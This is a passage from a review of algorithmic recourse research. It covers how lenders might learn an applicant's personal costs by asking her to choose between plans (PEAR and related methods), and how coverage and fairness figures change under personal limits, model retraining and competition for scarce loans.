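In the example, 75 of 100 people found longer hours easier than a degree. This could mean that all 100 leaned slightly towards longer hours, or that 75 would always choose the hours and the other 25 are full-time carers who could never work them. The model gives the same costs in both cases because it treats disagreement as chance. A change that is impossible for some people is therefore given a slightly higher cost for everyone. If the group split evenly, with strong feelings on both sides, the model would give the two changes equal costs, as if nobody minded which they made.

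Choudhury and colleagues avoided this by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each participant's own 25 choices. These personal weights correctly predicted 80.2% of later choices, which suggests that the formula can describe one person's preferences fairly well if it is fitted to that person's choices.

### Learning from one person's choices

Twenty-five choices are a lot to ask of an applicant, so a method that questions individuals needs well-chosen questions. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2024) presents PEAR, a method designed to choose them.

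PEAR treats a plan as a sequence of actions, and the cost of changing feature *k* from *s*ₖ to *s*′ₖ is:

*w*ₖ|*s*′ₖ − *s*ₖ| + Σⱼ *w*ⱼₖ*s*ⱼ

The first part is the person's own weight for the feature times the size of the change. The second part depends on the current values of related features, so the order of the actions matters. In the paper's example, both features start at 1 and have to reach 2, with *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0.5 and *w*₁₂ = 1. Changing the first feature costs 1. Changing the second costs 1.5 before the first has changed and 2.5 after it, so the whole plan costs 2.5 or 3.5.

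The weights are unknown at the start, and PEAR learns them as follows:

1. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that an applicant might have. De Toni and colleagues use a mixture of bell curves, so that different groups can have different typical preferences.
2. It shows the applicant two to four plans that would get her accepted and asks which she prefers.
3. It updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, which makes the weights that would explain her choice more probable.
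4. It uses the new distribution to pick the next set of plans.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it averages the weights and searches for a low-cost plan. The applicant can also stop earlier if she likes one of the options.

The update needs an assumption about how people choose. De Toni and colleagues use:

P(she picks plan *I*) = exp(−*λC*(*I*)) / Σ exp(−*λC*(*I*′))

The sum runs over the plans on offer. With two plans, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to the costs of whole plans for one person. A high *λ* means she almost always picks the lower-cost plan.

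Suppose every applicant is either a worker or a studier. For workers, longer hours cost 1 and a degree costs 3, and for studiers the costs are reversed. The prior gives each kind a probability of 50%, and *λ* is 1. A studier would pick the degree 88% of the time and a worker 12% of the time. If an applicant picks the degree, the probability that she is a studier rises to 88%. If she picks the degree again in a second question, the probability rises to 98%.

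PEAR picks each question by its expected utility of selection, which is the negative of the expected cost of the plan the applicant would choose. If she always chooses the cheapest plan, this is the negative of Yadav and colleagues' Expected Minimum Cost. In the example, the expected minimum cost is 1 for a list with both longer hours and a degree, and 2 for a list with only one of them. A varied list is therefore both the best advice to send an applicant whose costs are unknown and the best question to ask her. COLS stops after sending the list, while PEAR also uses her answer.

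Finding the best list exactly would take too long, so the program adds one plan at a time. De Toni and colleagues cite a guarantee that this achieves at least 63% of the best list's utility. But their utilities are negative costs. If the best list has a utility of −1, 63% of that is −0.63, which is better than the best possible list. The guarantee makes sense only if utility means the improvement over some baseline.

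### What ten questions achieved

De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated applicants from the Adult-Income and GiveMeSomeCredit datasets, asking each one between zero and ten questions. They measured regret, the extra cost of the suggested plan compared with the applicant's ideal plan. A regret of 1 means the plan is no better than one based on the population's average weights, and 0 means it is ideal.

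| Regret | Adult-Income | GiveMeSomeCredit |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1 | 1 |
| Ten questions, two plans each, imperfect answers | about 0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Ten questions, four plans each, perfect answers | about 0.09 | about 0.15 |

Asking a few questions reduced regret considerably in every setting. De Toni and colleagues say the resulting plans cost at least 50% less, but regret measures only the avoidable part of the cost. If the ideal plan cost 80 and the average-based plan cost 100, a regret of 0.45 would mean a cost of 89, which is 11% less than the average-based plan.

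They also compared PEAR after ten questions, with imperfect answers, with methods that used the population's average weights. Validity here is the share of people for whom a method found a successful plan:

| Method | Adult-Income: validity | Adult-Income: cost | GiveMeSomeCredit: validity | GiveMeSomeCredit: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR | 100% | 146.5 | 89% | 100.2 |
| CSCF, an evolutionary search | 78% | 154.3 | 57% | 100.7 |
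| FARE, the search that PEAR adapts | 90% | 285.6 | 86% | 161.8 |
| FACE | 15% | 397.5 | 24% | 327.2 |

On Adult-Income, PEAR's plans cost about half as much as FARE's, but only 5% less than CSCF's, which were made without asking applicants any questions. PEAR also found plans for many more people than CSCF, so the two average costs cover different groups. PEAR's questions can't explain why it found plans for more people, since an applicant's answers don't affect which profiles the model accepts.

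The tests share a weakness with those of Yadav and colleagues. De Toni and colleagues sampled the simulated users' weights from a mixture of six bell curves, the same kind of distribution as PEAR's prior, and generated their imperfect answers with the formula PEAR uses to interpret them. They also drew by hand the graph of which features affect the cost of changing others, but when they removed every link from it, the average cost on Adult-Income rose by only 18%, to 172.5, still far below FARE's.

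They agree that such methods need testing on real users, but they think it is difficult to create a realistic situation in which people feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in something that matters to their lives. The newest work in this line still uses simulated answers. *Personalized Causal Recourse* (Tampieri, De Toni and Giudici, 2026) uses questions to learn how each person's features affect one another, and reports promising results but continuing trouble with complex, non-linear relationships. Real people may also find these questions harder than choosing between plans, because an applicant can prefer one plan to another without knowing how much a raise would add to her savings.

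### Ruling out costs without a prior

A prior can be wrong, and Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, do without one. They start with every cost function of a certain form and use each answer to rule some of them out. For a person with profile *x*₀, the cost of reaching profile *x* is:

(*x* − *x*₀)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *x*₀)

The matrix *A* holds the person's preferences. Its diagonal entries are weights for single features, and the other entries determine how much more or less two changes cost together than separately. Suppose ten extra hours of work a week have cost *a* and a degree has cost *b*. If the applicant prefers the ten hours to the degree, *a* is at most *b*. The formula squares each change, so twenty extra hours have cost 4*a*. If she prefers the degree to the twenty hours, *b* is at most 4*a*. Together, these two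 answers put the cost of the degree between one and four times that of the ten hours.

To choose the next question, the program finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set of remaining matrices. It then looks for two accepted profiles whose comparison would cut the set as close to that centre as possible, so that either answer rules out a large part. Checking every pair would be slow, so a faster version compares only profiles with similar estimated costs. These comparisons also tend to be informative, because the answer is hard to predict. The final recommendation takes the whole remaining set into account, not just its centre.

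Nguyen and colleagues object that PEAR needs a graph of causes, which lenders rarely have. De Toni and colleagues have a fair answer, since PEAR's formula also works without the graph, as a plain weighted sum. The squared formula also has limits, because it gives a $500 raise the same cost as a $500 pay cut if nothing else changes, and no finite matrix can make a change impossible.

### Asking for scores, limits and rankings

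An applicant could also state her preferences directly, as in UP-AR, the method in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu, 2023). She scores each numerical feature by the share of total effort she wants to spend on it, and ranks the categorical features in the order she would change them. She can also set upper and lower limits for any feature.

Their example has three people with the same file, each asking for $8,072 over 30 months without a guarantor. The method of Ustun and colleagues gives all three the same advice, while UP-AR adapts it:

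| | Ustun and colleagues | Alice | Bob | Chris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred split between duration and amount | not used | 80:20 | 80:20 | 20:80 |
| Open to finding a guarantor | not used | yes | no | yes |
| Suggested duration in months | 25 | 20 | 10 | 27 |
| Suggested loan | $5,669 | $7,372 | $6,472 | $5,272 |
| Suggested guarantor | yes | yes | no | yes |

Alice and Bob want the same split, but Bob has to repay within ten months because he won't look for a guarantor.

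Yetukuri and colleagues measured how far the split of effort was from the one each person requested. For a neural network on GiveMeSomeCredit, UP-AR's average error was 0.07, against 0.16 to 0.18 for five other methods. On Adult-Income with a neural network, its error of 0.10 was no better than most of the others'. This is a useful test of whether the program follows instructions, but it ignores the total effort. A plan that took ten times the effort would get a perfect score if it kept to the requested split. UP-AR also calculates effort from percentile ranks, so an applicant who asks for "80% of the effort" may mean something quite different.

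They also asked 40 students and employees what they would expect from a bank after a refusal. Sixty percent wanted to influence the suggestions by giving preference scores, 30% wanted several lists of suggestions, and 10% wanted a single list or something else. This is some evidence that people would accept the extra work. However, none of them had to produce any scores, and people may want to give scores but still find it hard, as Rawal and Lakkaraju claim they do.

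### Real people at the controls

In *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) tested a system inspired by PEAR with 12 people, recruited mainly through a local university. Each participant played two fictional loan applicants. For one, they used a guided website that showed a single plan, asked them to rate the plan and the difficulty of each change in it, and offered a new plan if they wanted one. For the other, they used an exploratory website, modelled on GAM Coach, that showed several plans and let them set limits on any feature they could change.

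The participants rated both websites on six scales, including efficiency and ease of use, and none of the differences between the two was statistically significant. Their comments were mixed. One said that the exploratory version "took too much time and confused me", while another found it more exciting because she had more control. Esfahani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

With so few participants, the study could have detected only very large differences. It also provides little evidence about whether PEAR learns costs correctly, because participants rated plans instead of choosing between them, and someone playing a fictional applicant has no real costs for the program to learn. The best evidence that a program can learn a real person's costs is still the 80.2% result from Choudhury and colleagues, whose participants at least answered for themselves.

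### What choices between plans leave out

Even perfect answers to these questions would not show whether an applicant could carry out any of the plans. With PEAR she picks her favourite plan, and Nguyen and colleagues let her say that she is indifferent, but neither method's basic question lets her answer "I couldn't do any of these". A carer who has to choose between five and ten extra hours will pick five, even if she can manage neither, and her choice will show only that five is easier. Choudhury and colleagues, who let people reject both options, argue that a lender could ask applicants for their limits. Similarly, Budde and colleagues treat some features from the start as ones that a particular person cannot change.

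The answers also don't determine the overall level of a person's costs. Nguyen and colleagues note that multiplying all the costs by the same number would not change any answer, so they fix the scale themselves. In PEAR, the scale depends on how consistently a person chooses, so someone who hesitates between plans looks the same as someone who finds every plan easy. Choices can therefore help a lender pick the best plan for one applicant, but they can't make her costs comparable with anyone else's, which the fraction satisfied and the population average cost require.

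### Language models as judges

The number of pairs to compare in a survey grows quickly. Twenty features make 190 pairs, and if each feature can change by ten different amounts, the 200 possible changes make 19,900 pairs. A language model could label all of them in place of human judges. Kenny and colleagues tried this in their benchmark of cost functions, using prompts that explained what a cost should reflect. They set out to judge popular cost functions from both a computational and a human point of view, and devised four tests of whether the functions meet the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods built on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only with the additional labels from language models. They recommend this combination for practical use.

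This advice is useful for a lender that needs one cost function for everybody, and following it is probably better than scaling features by their range. But a function can meet minimum requirements and still be wrong about a particular applicant. Even a language model that reproduced average human judgement perfectly would rate longer hours as easier than a degree, which is right for 75 people in the earlier example and wrong for 25. A lender could find out which group an applicant is in only by asking her.

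An average can still be a good starting point for questions to an individual. De Toni and colleagues say that PEAR's prior could come from population data or expert opinion, and labels from a language model could serve the same purpose. In the example with workers and studiers, suppose that 75% of applicants are now workers under the prior. A single choice of the degree raises the probability that the applicant is a studier to 71%. If the labels had exaggerated how much people agree, so that the prior put the share of workers at 99%, two such choices would raise that probability only to 36%, and it would take a third to reach 80%. A language model used to supply a prior should therefore reproduce people's disagreements as well as their average, and a single list of Bradley-Terry strengths doesn't record those disagreements.

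De Toni and colleagues have a similar worry about small groups whose preferences the prior fails to describe. They suggest collecting more data on these groups or asking more questions, but asking more questions puts the extra work on the people whose preferences the prior describes worst.

### Effort, privacy and honesty

Choudhury and colleagues had people make choices in an interview that took about an hour, including the time they spent explaining their reasons, and covered only five features. PEAR's ten questions would be quicker, but each option can involve several actions, and larger sets of options reduce regret but require more reading. Yetukuri and colleagues suggest showing applicants default scores that they can adjust. An hour of questions is short compared with a two-year degree, so it seems worthwhile when the possible plans are demanding and differ a lot.

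Privacy is a harder problem. An applicant reveals less by choosing between two plans than by explaining her reasons, but a lender who sees her avoid every plan with longer hours may still guess that she is ill or caring for someone. De Toni and colleagues accept that the questions may be sensitive and that lenders may need legal advice on handling the answers.

People also make mistakes and change their minds. PEAR allows for mistakes by assuming that people sometimes pick the higher-cost plan. Nguyen and colleagues add a small margin to every comparison and extend their method to contradictory answers. Both methods treat the person's costs as fixed. None of these studies covers the years a degree might take, during which an applicant could have a child or lose a job.

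Applicants might also answer dishonestly. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the questions and cite research on defending against this, while Yetukuri and colleagues leave truthful reporting to future work. If the answers only decide which of several acceptable plans a person sees, she has little to gain from lying, because she would get worse advice. She has more reason to lie if she suspects that the lender will use her answers for anything else. For example, a carer who can't work more hours has good reason to hide this if she fears it will count against her next application. If she does hide it, the program will advise her to work more hours.

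## How many people remain served under personal limits, retraining and competition?

If a carer hides from her lender that she can't work longer hours, the lender will count her as covered by advice that she can't follow. Coverage figures are accurate only if the assumptions behind them are true. Researchers usually assume that everyone can change the same features, that the model won't change before people reapply, and that one person's success doesn't reduce anyone else's chances. A few experiments drop one of these assumptions, but none drops all three.

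### When people can change fewer things

Budde and colleagues tested personal limits on artificial Loan data, in which equations modelled on German Credit generate each applicant's age, gender, education, income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. People can act only on the last four, and the researchers randomly chose which of these each person could change. A solver with access to the true equations then searched for the lowest-cost action that leads to acceptance, excluding any action that would give the person a less likely profile than their present one.

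| Features each person can change | People with valid, plausible recourse | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 |

The mean cost includes only people for whom the solver found an action. It rises by only 0.02 between the first row and the last, although 739 of every 1,000 people lose their recourse. Between two features and one, it drops slightly while the share of people served falls by more than half.

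Coverage and mean cost also fell together on GiveMeSomeCredit, a dataset of real borrowers' records. A faster solver found successful advice for 88.0% of people when they could change all four actionable features, and for 75.3% when each person could change a random selection of them. The mean cost fell from 0.579 to 0.549, so a lender that tracked only the average would have recorded an improvement.

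Much of the loss in coverage on the Loan data comes from the plausibility rule. Without it, the solver found an accepted profile for 99.4% of people who could change two features and 87.6% of those who could change one. The mean cost for the one-feature group rose from 0.077 to 0.135 because the average now included people with harder routes. But only a quarter of the new profiles were at least as likely as the ones they replaced.

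The plausibility rule compares each person's new profile with her old one, so a rejected applicant with an unusual profile can move almost anywhere, while one with the most common profile in the data can't move at all. The solver also searches each feature only between minus two and plus two times its present value, so a value that starts near zero can hardly change. Both choices probably make 22% an underestimate of how many people could get a loan. Coverage still falls without the plausibility rule, but going from two features to one then lowers it by 12 percentage points instead of 32.

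Coverage also depends on which feature a person can still change. Under the plausibility rule, the solver served 25.9% of people when the only feature left to change was income or loan amount, but 16.6% when it was savings or loan duration. In the Loan equations, a higher income also raises savings and a smaller loan also shortens its duration, so one action changes two features.

### High validity from implausible advice

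The faster solver, iCARMA, consists mainly of two neural networks that Budde and colleagues train in advance. One selects the features to change, and the other selects how much to change them. When people could change three or four features, iCARMA took about ten minutes to generate recommendations for the whole Loan population, while the exact solver took more than two hours.

iCARMA never touches a feature that a person has ruled out. It treats plausibility more loosely, as something to encourage during training and not as a condition on each piece of advice. When few features are available, it therefore keeps finding profiles that the model accepts, but they become less and less likely:

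| Features each person can change | Accepted by the model | At least as likely as before |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two features, at most 48.1% of people can receive advice that passes both tests, fewer than the 53.9% the exact solver serves. With one feature, the limit is 25.8%, a little above the exact solver's 22.0%. Nearly all of iCARMA's apparent advantage in validity therefore comes from advice that the exact solver would not have given.

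Budde and colleagues also considered the case where people can only rank features by difficulty and can't rule any out. The exact solver again served 95.9% of people. But under one way of turning ranks into costs, 44.3% of people received advice that involved changing the feature they had ranked last, which would be useless to anyone who couldn't change that feature.

### After the lender retrains its model

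Advice can also fail because the lender has replaced its model by the time the applicant reapplies. Ahmed and colleagues generated advice for a model trained on German Credit and then checked it against another trained on South German Credit, a corrected version of the same records. They tested only methods designed to withstand such changes. These are the results of four of them with neural networks:

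| Method | Accepted by the first model | Accepted by both models | Share of the first successes that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAS | 92% | 42% | 46% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% | 76% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% | 76% |
| LARR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The published definition of future validity is ambiguous because the text describes it as a share of the suggestions that worked at first, while the formula divides by everyone tested. The figures fit the formula. APAS's 42% is exactly 21 of the 50 people tested, but no whole number out of the 46 people it first served rounds to 42%. APAS therefore lost 25 of those 46 people when the model changed, and CVAS and ROAR each lost 11.

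APAS may have done badly because its suggestions stay close to the decision boundary, and profiles just past the boundary are the first to be rejected when it moves. On the benchmark's credit-default network, LARR's suggestions were on average nearly nine times as far from the applicant as APAS's, and ROAR's were about ten times as far. However, LARR's perfect score is not a reliable guide to how it will do on other data, since it found no accepted profile for anyone on the COMPAS network.

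The test was small and used a single replacement model. It included no ordinary distance method, so it can't show how much protection the special methods add. It also didn't count the people the new model would have accepted without any change. A correction to old records may also differ from how a lender's data changes over the two years it takes someone to earn a degree.

### When recourse itself changes the model

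People who follow advice also enter the data the lender uses to train its next model. Altmeyer, Angela and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated 50 rounds of this process, with nobody new joining the population. In each round, 5% of the people in the unfavourable class carried out their advice exactly. The researchers then relabelled them as good cases and trained the model further on the updated data.

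Wachter's method leaves people just over the model's decision boundary. Once they are recorded as good borrowers, retraining moves the boundary further towards the people the model used to reject, so the next applicants need to change less. On artificial data with overlapping classes, the final and original models disagreed about up to nearly 25% of people. Predictions on separate test cases also got worse. For credit-card default, the average F-score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by more than ten percentage points in the worst case.

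A boundary that moves this way lets more people in, so the 25% does not count people who lost their loans. The harm to others comes from how the institution reacts. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a bank that ends up lending to people who are more likely to default, and a university that admits students who are more likely to fail and then stops giving advice, so later applicants lose a route to admission that earlier ones had.

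The results depend heavily on the assumption that everyone who follows the advice becomes a good borrower. A real lender would see who repaid. If many of these borrowers defaulted, retraining might move the decision boundary the other way and invalidate the advice that other people were still following.

Altmeyer and colleagues propose adding the effect on others to what a method minimises:

loss + *λ*₁ · (cost to the applicant) + *λ*₂ · (cost to others)

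The loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired decision. One version of the last term, called ClaPROAR, penalises profiles that are hard for the current model to classify as good. Another pulls the applicant towards the average profile in the favourable class. A simpler remedy was to require a predicted probability of 0.9 for acceptance instead of 0.5. All three reduced the shifts on the overlapping artificial data, but the results on real records were less clear.

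These remedies generally require larger changes from each applicant. In *Recourse Bench*, ClaPROAR's average distance on the linear credit model was 0.345, nearly three times that of Wachter's method. Ranking methods by distance would penalize ClaPROAR for this, although the extra distance is partly meant to protect other people.

### When there are only so many loans

Even if the model stays fixed, an applicant can follow all the advice she was given and still be rejected because others followed theirs. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies a lender that can accept only a fixed share of applicants. The lender scores everyone, accepts those with the highest scores, advises some of the rest and then ranks everyone again with the same model. If enough people raise their scores, the cut-off rises.

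Suppose a lender has four loans and ten applicants. The top four have 55, 50, 45 and 40 points, so the cut-off is 40. The lender tells each of the other six how to reach 40, and they all do it. Three loans go to the people with 55, 50 and 45 points, and seven people tie at 40 for the last one. Each of the six has a one in seven chance of getting it. If one of them had reached 46 instead, she would have been certain to get a loan, and nobody with 40 points would have got one.

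In Jabbari's experiments, helping people reach the original cut-off took effort but barely improved their chances compared with people who did nothing. This is a serious problem for methods that look for the smallest sufficient change, because they aim at exactly that cut-off.

Jabbari's own method selects whom to advise and a target score for each of them, taking into account the expected rise in the cut-off. It minimises *C* − *λV*, where *V* is the share of initially rejected people who end up accepted and *C* is the average effort across all initially rejected people. That average includes people who received no advice, whose effort is zero, and people who made the changes but were still rejected. A higher *λ* gives more weight to acceptance.

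Each person also has a budget, the most effort that the advice may demand of her. The table shows what happened on income records from California when Jabbari raised it, with the last column dividing the average effort by the success rate:

| Policy | Budget | Success | Average effort | Effort per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal targets | 0.25 | 9.6% | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Personal targets | 1.5 | 51.4% | 1.11 | 2.16 |
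| One target for everyone | 1.5 | about 51% | 0.61 | about 1.2 |

With the larger budget, more than five times as many people succeeded, but each approval took about four times as much effort. A single target for everyone achieved about the same success as personal targets with little more than half the effort, so personal targets were not worth the extra effort here. Across all of Jabbari's experiments, however, personal targets reached the highest success rates.

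### The effort behind each approval

At the larger budget, the effort per approval is 2.16, which is above the limit for any one person because the total includes the effort of people whom the lender turned down again. A score that averages only over suggestions does not account for these repeat rejections.

If a lender advises ten people to make changes that cost 0.5 each, and four of them get loans, the cost per suggestion is 0.5 and the cost per approval is 5/4, or 1.25. If the lender instead advises five people, at 0.7 each, and four get loans, the cost per suggestion rises to 0.7, but the cost per approval falls to 0.875. The two costs are the same when nobody competes and all the advice works.

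In one of Jabbari's tests on artificial data, the average effort was 0.148 and 13.9% of rejected people succeeded when the program chose whom to advise. When it advised everyone who could reach the original cut-off, the average effort rose to 0.223, but the success rate rose only to 14.4%. Each additional approval took about 15 units of effort, compared with about 1 per approval under the selective policy, because nearly all the extra effort went into failed attempts.

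People don't always follow their recommendations, and under competition this helps those who do. On German Credit, when half of the people carried out their recommendations rather than all, the average effort halved but the success rate fell only from 31.2% to 20.9%, so the effort per approval dropped from 1.58 to 1.18.

However, these approvals don't increase the number of loans. In the budget experiment the lender accepts 40% of applicants, so out of 100 people, 40 get loans at first and 60 don't. With a success rate of 51.4%, about 31 of the 60 later get loans, and about 31 of the original 40 lose theirs. Even perfect advice couldn't raise the success rate above 40/60, or 67%. An ordinary coverage score would count the 31 people who gained loans but not the 31 who lost them.

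The figures for effort also depend on simplifications. Everybody has the same budget, and effort is the straight-line distance between profiles. The program can move a person partway between two categories, such as two occupations, which nobody can do in practice. A better measure of effort may change the amounts, but there should still be a gap between effort per suggestion and effort per approval, because it comes from the shortage of loans.

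### Who is left out

Rejected people may also be more constrained than the general population. In *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Venkatasubramanian and Alfano thought it likely that disadvantaged people need recourse most often yet "have the least bandwidth" to act on it, meaning the least time, energy, money and social connections. Budde and colleagues quote this passage.

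If they are right, an experiment that assigns personal limits at random will overstate coverage. Based on the exact solver's figures for the Loan data, about 59% of rejected people would have recourse if half could change all four features and half could change only one. If four in five could change only one, about 37% would have recourse.

Budde and colleagues built an example in which such limits affect some groups more than others. They assigned each person in the Loan data a race at random, so race had no connection with any other feature or with the model's decision. Everyone could change two features, which were income and savings for most people with "privileged" options and loan amount and duration for most of the others. They gave the privileged options to 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people. Non-white people then received more costly and less plausible advice, and non-white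 women fared worst.

Women already faced higher costs than men when everyone could change all four features. The gap grew when Budde and colleagues assigned the privileged options at random, and it became much larger when they assigned those options to the top quarter of earners. The researchers built these links into the simulation, so the results don't show how large the gaps are in real lending. But an auditor who assumed that everyone had the same options would have missed the racial gap altogether.

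Yadav and colleagues compared men and women in their simulation on Adult-Income, where the hidden costs came from a random procedure. The ratios divide the men's figure by the women's, so 1 means equal treatment:

| Method | Coverage, women | Coverage, men | Ratio | Satisfied, women | Satisfied, men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE-Epsilon | 22.1% | 24.7% | 1.12 | 12.5% | 18.8% | 1.50 |
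| FACE-kNN | 36.3% | 32.3% | 0.89 | 29.9% | 21.5% | 0.72 |
| Actionable Recourse | 58.7% | 56.3% | 0.96 | 53.8% | 47.4% | 0.88 |
| COLS | 76.2% | 75.6% | 0.99 | 72.7% | 72.3% | 0.99 |
| P-COLS | 80.2% | 80.2% | 1.00 | 76.5% | 76.8% | 1.00 |

DiCE satisfied 4.7% of men and no women. In the simulation, COLS and P-COLS served more people of both sexes and came very close to equality. But the simulation drew editable features without regard to gender, so men and women had similar limits by design. If women more often had to look after children, a list built for the random population might serve them less well. A ratio of 1 also doesn't show how many people in each group have no option.

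### Counting approvals within a budget

Comparing average costs can make the wrong group look disadvantaged. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ten employees whom a company's software turned down for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. The average cost of recourse is 2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, so the second seems worse off. Its average is higher because one person has a cost of 6. If nobody can realistically manage a cost above 2, 80% of the second group can get promoted, but only 60% of the first.

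The auditing method FACTS compares the share of each group that can gain acceptance within a given cost. It finds subgroups that occur among both men and women, such as people of a certain age in a certain job, and tries the same set of changes on everyone in them. It can count the people who succeed with any of the changes, or look for the single change that helps the most people. The second approach suits a government or employer planning one programme for a whole group.

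On Adult-Income, FACTS singled out rejected people aged 41 to 50 who worked in sales. Moving into a managerial job would have led to acceptance for 39.7% of the men and 6.9% of the women, and no other change tested worked for a larger share of women. The gap between men and women in the share who could gain acceptance was about 30 percentage points at each of three cost limits, but the average cost among those who could gain acceptance was the same for both sexes.

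The results of FACTS depend on which changes the auditor allows. It found a bias against men among unmarried white people in their forties because getting married would have led to acceptance for 70.5% of the women, while no change worked for enough of the men. Few lenders would want to recommend marriage, and if the auditor excluded it, the women's advantage could disappear without any change to the classifier. Kavouras and colleagues recommend running the audit with different settings and several measures of fairness.

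Jabbari's results by gender show the same weakness of averages under competition. On the Adult data, the program advised 83.9% of the men who could reach the original cut-off and 66.7% of the women. The share of rejected applicants who were accepted rose by 23.1 percentage points for men and 11.4 for women. Average effort was lower for women, at 0.161 against 0.276, mainly because fewer of them received advice. Their effort per additional approval was higher, at about 1.41 against 1.19 for men.

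### Is the advice or the classifier at fault?

Yadav and colleagues warn that researchers risk attributing a model's bias to the recourse method, or vice versa. In their table, FACE-Epsilon served men better and FACE-kNN served women better, although both used the same classifier and simulated users, so this difference must come from the methods' advice rather than the model.

The FACTS audit's results for salespeople suggest that the classifier caused the gap between men and women. The audit applied the same job change to both groups and recorded the decisions, so a poor search for recourse can't explain why the change worked for so few of the women. The classifier may have responded to other recorded differences between the men and women, such as education, rather than to gender itself. Either way, a lender couldn't close the gap by describing the same job change differently.

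For a whole group, an auditor can compare the number of people whom a method serves with the number who have any recourse at all, which solvers can sometimes prove. Suppose some possible change would work for 90% of one group and 60% of another, and a method serves 75% and 57%:

| | Has recourse | Served by the method | Missed by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 75% | 15% |
| Group 2 | 60% | 57% | 3% |

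The method serves a share of group 2 that is 18 percentage points lower than that of group 1, which makes it look biased against group 2. But it misses far fewer people in group 2 who could have had help, so a perfect search would widen the gap to 30 points. To narrow the gap, the lender would have to change the classifier, or somebody would have to change what people in group 2 are able to do.

If the comparison ignores personal limits, the auditor might blame the carer for not following advice that she could never have followed. Budde and colleagues worry that recourse can make a social disadvantage look like a personal failing in this way. They suggest combining advice with help from governments or other third parties, but point out that people might then exaggerate their limits to get more help.

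Where loans or places are scarce, better advice mainly changes who gets them. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) study many applicants and several providers with limited capacity. They find that the best advice for each individual may stop working once all the applicants compete. In their experiments, small adjustments to the providers' capacity brought the total benefit close to its upper limit. They also describe a version that gives priority to the people with the worst outcomes, which requires deciding how much total benefit to give up to help them.
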